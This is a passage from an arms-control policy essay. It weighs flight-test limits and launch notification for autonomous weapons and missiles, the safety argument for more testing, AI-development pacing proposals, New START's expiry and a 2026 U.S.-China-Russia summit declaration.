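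Advance notice of launches is mainly meant to keep a test from looking like an attack. It does not slow weapons development, because a country can announce as many tests as it likes, but it would make a later cap on tests easier to police. If every country announced its launches, governments would have an agreed count, and an unannounced launch would stand out. Including space rockets helps because a government could otherwise describe a missile test as a satellite launch, as Western governments accuse North Korea of doing.

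### The safety objection

The most serious objection to a test limit on autonomous weapons is that they need more testing than other weapons. A missile follows a planned path to a chosen target, but an autonomous drone has to recognise targets in places its designers never saw, while an enemy tries to deceive it. If it fails, it may attack a civilian vehicle or its own side's soldiers.

A 2023 U.S. Defense Department directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires realistic tests of autonomous weapons against opponents who adapt, and further tests when engineers change the system. It does not apply to cyber weapons. If a treaty banned these tests, the United States would have to give up the weapons or drop its own rule. In wartime a government might well drop the rule and use drones that nobody had properly tested.

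Showing that a weapon is safe can require a lot of testing. Suppose a commander wants to be 95 percent confident that a drone misidentifies fewer than one target in a thousand. The drone would have to make about 3,000 independent decisions without an error, because a drone that misidentified one target in a thousand would have about a 5 percent chance of passing that test (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Engineers could test many of these decisions on recorded video, but enemies change their camouflage and tactics, and a software update may introduce new errors. Engineers could never finish this testing under a cap of a few trials a year.

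One possible reply from supporters of test limits is Gubrud's argument that governments will not rely on weapons they have not proven. This is persuasive for a small number of expensive first-strike missiles, whose failure could be disastrous for the attacker, but much weaker for cheap drones. An army may be satisfied if 40 out of 100 drones hit something useful, though many of the mistakes may harm civilians.

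A treaty could also ban only the tests that make a weapon more effective and allow those that make it safer. The 1996 nuclear test ban did not make this distinction, and it forbade hydronuclear experiments, which the United States had used mainly for safety. The distinction hardly exists for a drone's targeting program, because a trial that shows whether the drone ignores an ambulance also shows whether it finds the tank beside it.

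A treaty could also limit how armies use autonomous weapons. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended banning those whose effects nobody can adequately predict. A government that took this rule seriously would have to test more, whereas a test ban would reduce testing. Outsiders would struggle to check whether it had tested enough, but the rule would not put a careful government at a disadvantage.

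The safety objection seems decisive for drones but is weaker for long-range missiles, because a country can keep using missiles it has already tested and a treaty can allow some flights to check them. The number of flights matters, because six without a failure show with 95 percent confidence only that a missile works more than about 61 percent of the time. A country that had to divide six flights among several types would learn even less about each. Drafters could set a separate quota for missiles already in service, or accept that confidence in all of them will slowly decline.

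### Limiting the AI instead

If nobody can see the tests of an autonomous weapon, governments might limit the AI that helps design it. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same.

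Slowing AI development resembles a test ban in some ways. It would take effect before anyone builds a weapon, and it would delay tools that help develop many weapons, including those whose tests nobody can see. A voluntary pause would have the same weakness as a testing moratorium, since any company could end it. A pause might also preserve the leaders' advantage, so companies that are behind would have reason to object. Training the most capable models takes large data centres, which other governments can find through satellite images and power use.

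A limit on training AI models would be much harder to verify than a ban on nuclear explosions, because an observer outside a data centre cannot tell whether the computers are training a model, what the model is for, or whether it is better than the last one. A limit on training would also slow work in medicine and other civilian fields, whereas the nuclear test ban hindered civilian science very little.

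Much weapon design does not depend on the newest AI models. Designers can train a surrogate model like the one for laser fusion without them, and Aires Tide used an existing commercial model. Companies and armies would keep such tools during a pause, and any agreement among companies would not cover a weapons laboratory that trained its own models.

The pacing proposals also call for more testing, because evaluators would examine models for dangerous behaviour. This makes them more like safety rules for autonomous weapons than a test ban. They could delay the next generation of AI design tools, but a government that wanted to slow the development of a particular missile would do better to limit its flight tests.

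### New START's expiry and the Shenzhen declaration

Any new test limit would have to work without New START, which expired in February 2026. Russia had suspended its participation three years earlier. Putin offered to keep the treaty's numerical limits for another year, but Trump did not respond, according to Gulf Today.

New START did not stop the United States or Russia from developing new missiles, so its end removes no direct limit on weapon quality. It does make them more likely to shift their efforts into increasing the number of weapons. Huntington warned that states unable to improve their weapons would build more of them. Greenpeace cites an estimate by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that Russia could increase its deployed nuclear arsenal by up to 60 percent by putting more warheads on existing missiles. That would require no new missile design, and a cap on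 flight tests would probably not prevent it.

The halt in nuclear tests is also under strain. Chatham House's *Russia and the US put nuclear testing back on the table* (2025) reports that Putin ordered officials to draft proposals for resuming Russian tests, citing uncertainty about American plans.

Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the text that Trump, Putin and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November. Only the last of its four points concerns weapons. The leaders repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The declaration does not mention testing, limits on missiles or AI.

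According to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), the leaders set no timetable, and Putin said nobody would be forced to comply. Trump said he and Xi agreed that guardrails for AI were good, but the declaration did not include this.

China has consistently refused three-way talks on reducing nuclear arsenals because its own is much smaller than those of the other two countries. A test limit would avoid that objection, since it does not require equal numbers, though China might object that it has less test data. Giving notice of launches would be an even smaller concession for China. China rejected the August call, but that text came from the United States and its partners and criticised recent tests in the Pacific. China might more readily accept a rule it had helped to write. Its foreign minister, Wang Yi, said after the summit that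 officials from the three countries would continue to coordinate.
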